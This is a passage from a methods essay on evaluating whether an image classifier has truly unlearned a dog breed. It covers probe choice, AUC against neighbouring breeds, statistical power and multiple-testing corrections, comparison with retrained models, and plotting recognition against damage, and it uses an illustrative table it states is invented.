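The choice of comparison pictures matters as much as the type of probe. Suppose that an edited network can tell long-coated dogs from everything else but cannot tell 21 long-coated breeds apart. A probe that ranks pictures by "long-coated dog" would place a Tibetan terrier above a picture from 979 of the retained classes and tie with the other 20. Its AUC, with ties counted as half, would be

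(979 + 0.5 × 20) / 999 = 99%

If the features contained nothing specific to the breed, a probe comparing it with only the other long-coated breeds would have an AUC of 50%. The main probe should therefore compare the target with its neighbours. Using AUC also avoids having to choose a cut-off.

A good set of readouts includes:

- **Linear probes at several depths.** Yu and colleagues calculate the forgetting gap separately for early, middle and late layers. An edit to the last layer cannot remove the breed from earlier ones. Whether that matters depends on whether anyone outside can access those layers.
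- **Nonlinear classifiers.** The tester should fix their size in advance and train them on the retrained models' features too.
- **A measure that involves no training.** Yu and colleagues divide the squared distance between the target's mean and the other pictures' mean by the total variance within the two groups. This avoids differences in how well probes train, but a low value can be misleading. If the means are four standard deviations apart in one direction, the best linear classifier is 97.7% accurate on balanced groups. With 2,048 features of equal variance, the score would be only 0.004.
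- **Relearning.** The tester should fix the pictures, learning rate and stopping rule beforehand, and report accuracy on the neighbours throughout.

The more readouts a tester tries, the more likely it is that one of them will recover the breed. Reporting the most successful readout makes sense for a security test, but the tester must then compare it with the most successful readout from each retrained model.

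### How much damage 50 pictures can reveal

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n pictures is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 5.7 points for 50 pictures and 2.5 points for five breeds together, with 250 pictures. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±11 and ±5 points. Even with zero correct answers out of 50, the true forget accuracy could be almost 6%.

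Comparisons before and after an edit can be more precise, because both networks classify the same pictures. McNemar's test, which Kousar and Zia used, counts only the pictures that one network classifies correctly and the other doesn't. If an edit had no effect on accuracy, losses (pictures classified correctly only before the edit) and gains (pictures classified correctly only after it) would be equally likely. For a breed with 50 pictures, six losses and no gains are a 12-point drop, which is statistically significant (two-sided p = 0.03). With three gains, significance requires 12 losses, a net drop of 18 points.

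If 4% of pictures change in each direction by chance, real damage must be about 20 points for one breed, or 7 points for five breeds together, to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% level. A 10-point loss in a single breed would therefore go undetected more often than not. Kodge and colleagues' smallest loss over five similar classes was 11.6 points, which a test on 250 pictures would probably detect.

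Testing many breeds separately also makes false alarms more likely. With five independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. With 117, it is over 99%, and about six harmless changes would look significant. The Holm procedure corrects for this by requiring the lowest p-value to be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next lowest to be below 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value misses its threshold. With no gains, the worst-hit breed would then need eight losses out of 50 to be significant if the list has five breeds, and 13 if it has 117. A single test on all five neighbours together is therefore the better main result.

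A non-significant loss does not show that an edit is harmless. Kousar and Zia instead chose a margin of 0.10 points for the difference between real and shuffled ablations, and required the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within it. With the chance changes assumed above, the interval would be about ±6.6 points for a neighbour breed and about ±2.9 for five breeds together. Even with no measured loss, a test on 250 pictures could only rule out average losses of about 3 points or more.

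None of these figures covers variation between target breeds, training runs or random choices in the edit. A general claim about a method therefore needs tests on several target breeds, and the standard error should be calculated from how much the results differ between breeds.

### When retraining is too expensive

A comparison with retraining needs more models than most studies have. An edited network that is no different from ten retrained models still has a one in eleven chance of having the highest probe accuracy. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 retrained models. One ImageNet retraining took Kim, Cha and Kim more than three days, so 19 would take about two months on the same equipment.

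A tester could save compute by training small networks with and without the target, as Kravets and colleagues did for CLIP. They also tested how well each model could learn the missing classes from a few examples, and found a similar pattern in edited models and in models that had never seen those classes. For dogs, a tester could train only on ImageNet's dog breeds, which make up about 12% of its training pictures, so each run would take roughly an eighth of the time. The results may not carry over to a larger network with all 1,000 classes, but they would show how much retrained models vary and whether the removal method produces a similar model.

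Another option is to probe the original network for a breed that ImageNet does not include, such as the Havanese, which is also small and long-coated. Probe accuracy on the Havanese gives a rough idea of how recognisable a breed can be without labelled training pictures. Several such breeds would be better than one, because some are easier to recognise than others.

Without retrained models, the tester can still compare accuracy on the neighbours with that of the original network and the negative-bias baseline, and report whether the breed is recognisable. But the tester cannot say whether the target's pictures still influence the network.

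### Plotting recognition against damage

Most methods have a setting that controls how strong the edit is, such as the number of channels or the learning rate. Reporting a single strength can make the worse of two methods look better. The invented results below give probe AUC for the target against its neighbours, and how many points of accuracy the neighbours lose. Forget accuracy is zero at the medium and strong settings.

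| Strength | Method A: AUC | Method A: loss | Method B: AUC | Method B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 95% | 1 | 92% | 2 |
| Medium | 90% | 4 | 75% | 6 |
| Strong | 75% | 15 | 60% | 12 |

When each method is made just strong enough to bring the AUC down to 75%, the neighbours lose 15 points with method A and only 6 with method B. But if one study reported A at medium strength and another reported B at full strength, A would seem to do a third as much damage as B.

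A plot should put residual recognition on one axis and damage to neighbours on the other, with one point per removal strength. A method is better than another if it does less damage at the same level of recognition. The negative-bias baseline appears as a single point with no damage and the same probe AUC as the original network. Retrained models appear as a cluster, which is the target if the goal is to match retraining. Separate plots for linear probes, nonlinear probes and relearning would show whether a method outperforms others on only one kind of readout.

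The plot should also include random edits of increasing size. *Refit the Probe* plots the damage from removing an increasing number of targeted directions next to the damage from removing the same number of random ones. For dog breeds, it would be fairer to match the random edits to the targeted ones by size. If the targeted and random curves meet at high strength, the method is no longer removing the breed selectively at that strength.

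The tester should choose a strength on the tuning pictures and mark it on the plot before looking at the scoring pictures. Otherwise, with 20 strengths to choose from, the best-looking point may look best only because of chance results on a few pictures. The tester should compute error bars for each point by both repeating the edit with different random seeds and resampling the pictures.
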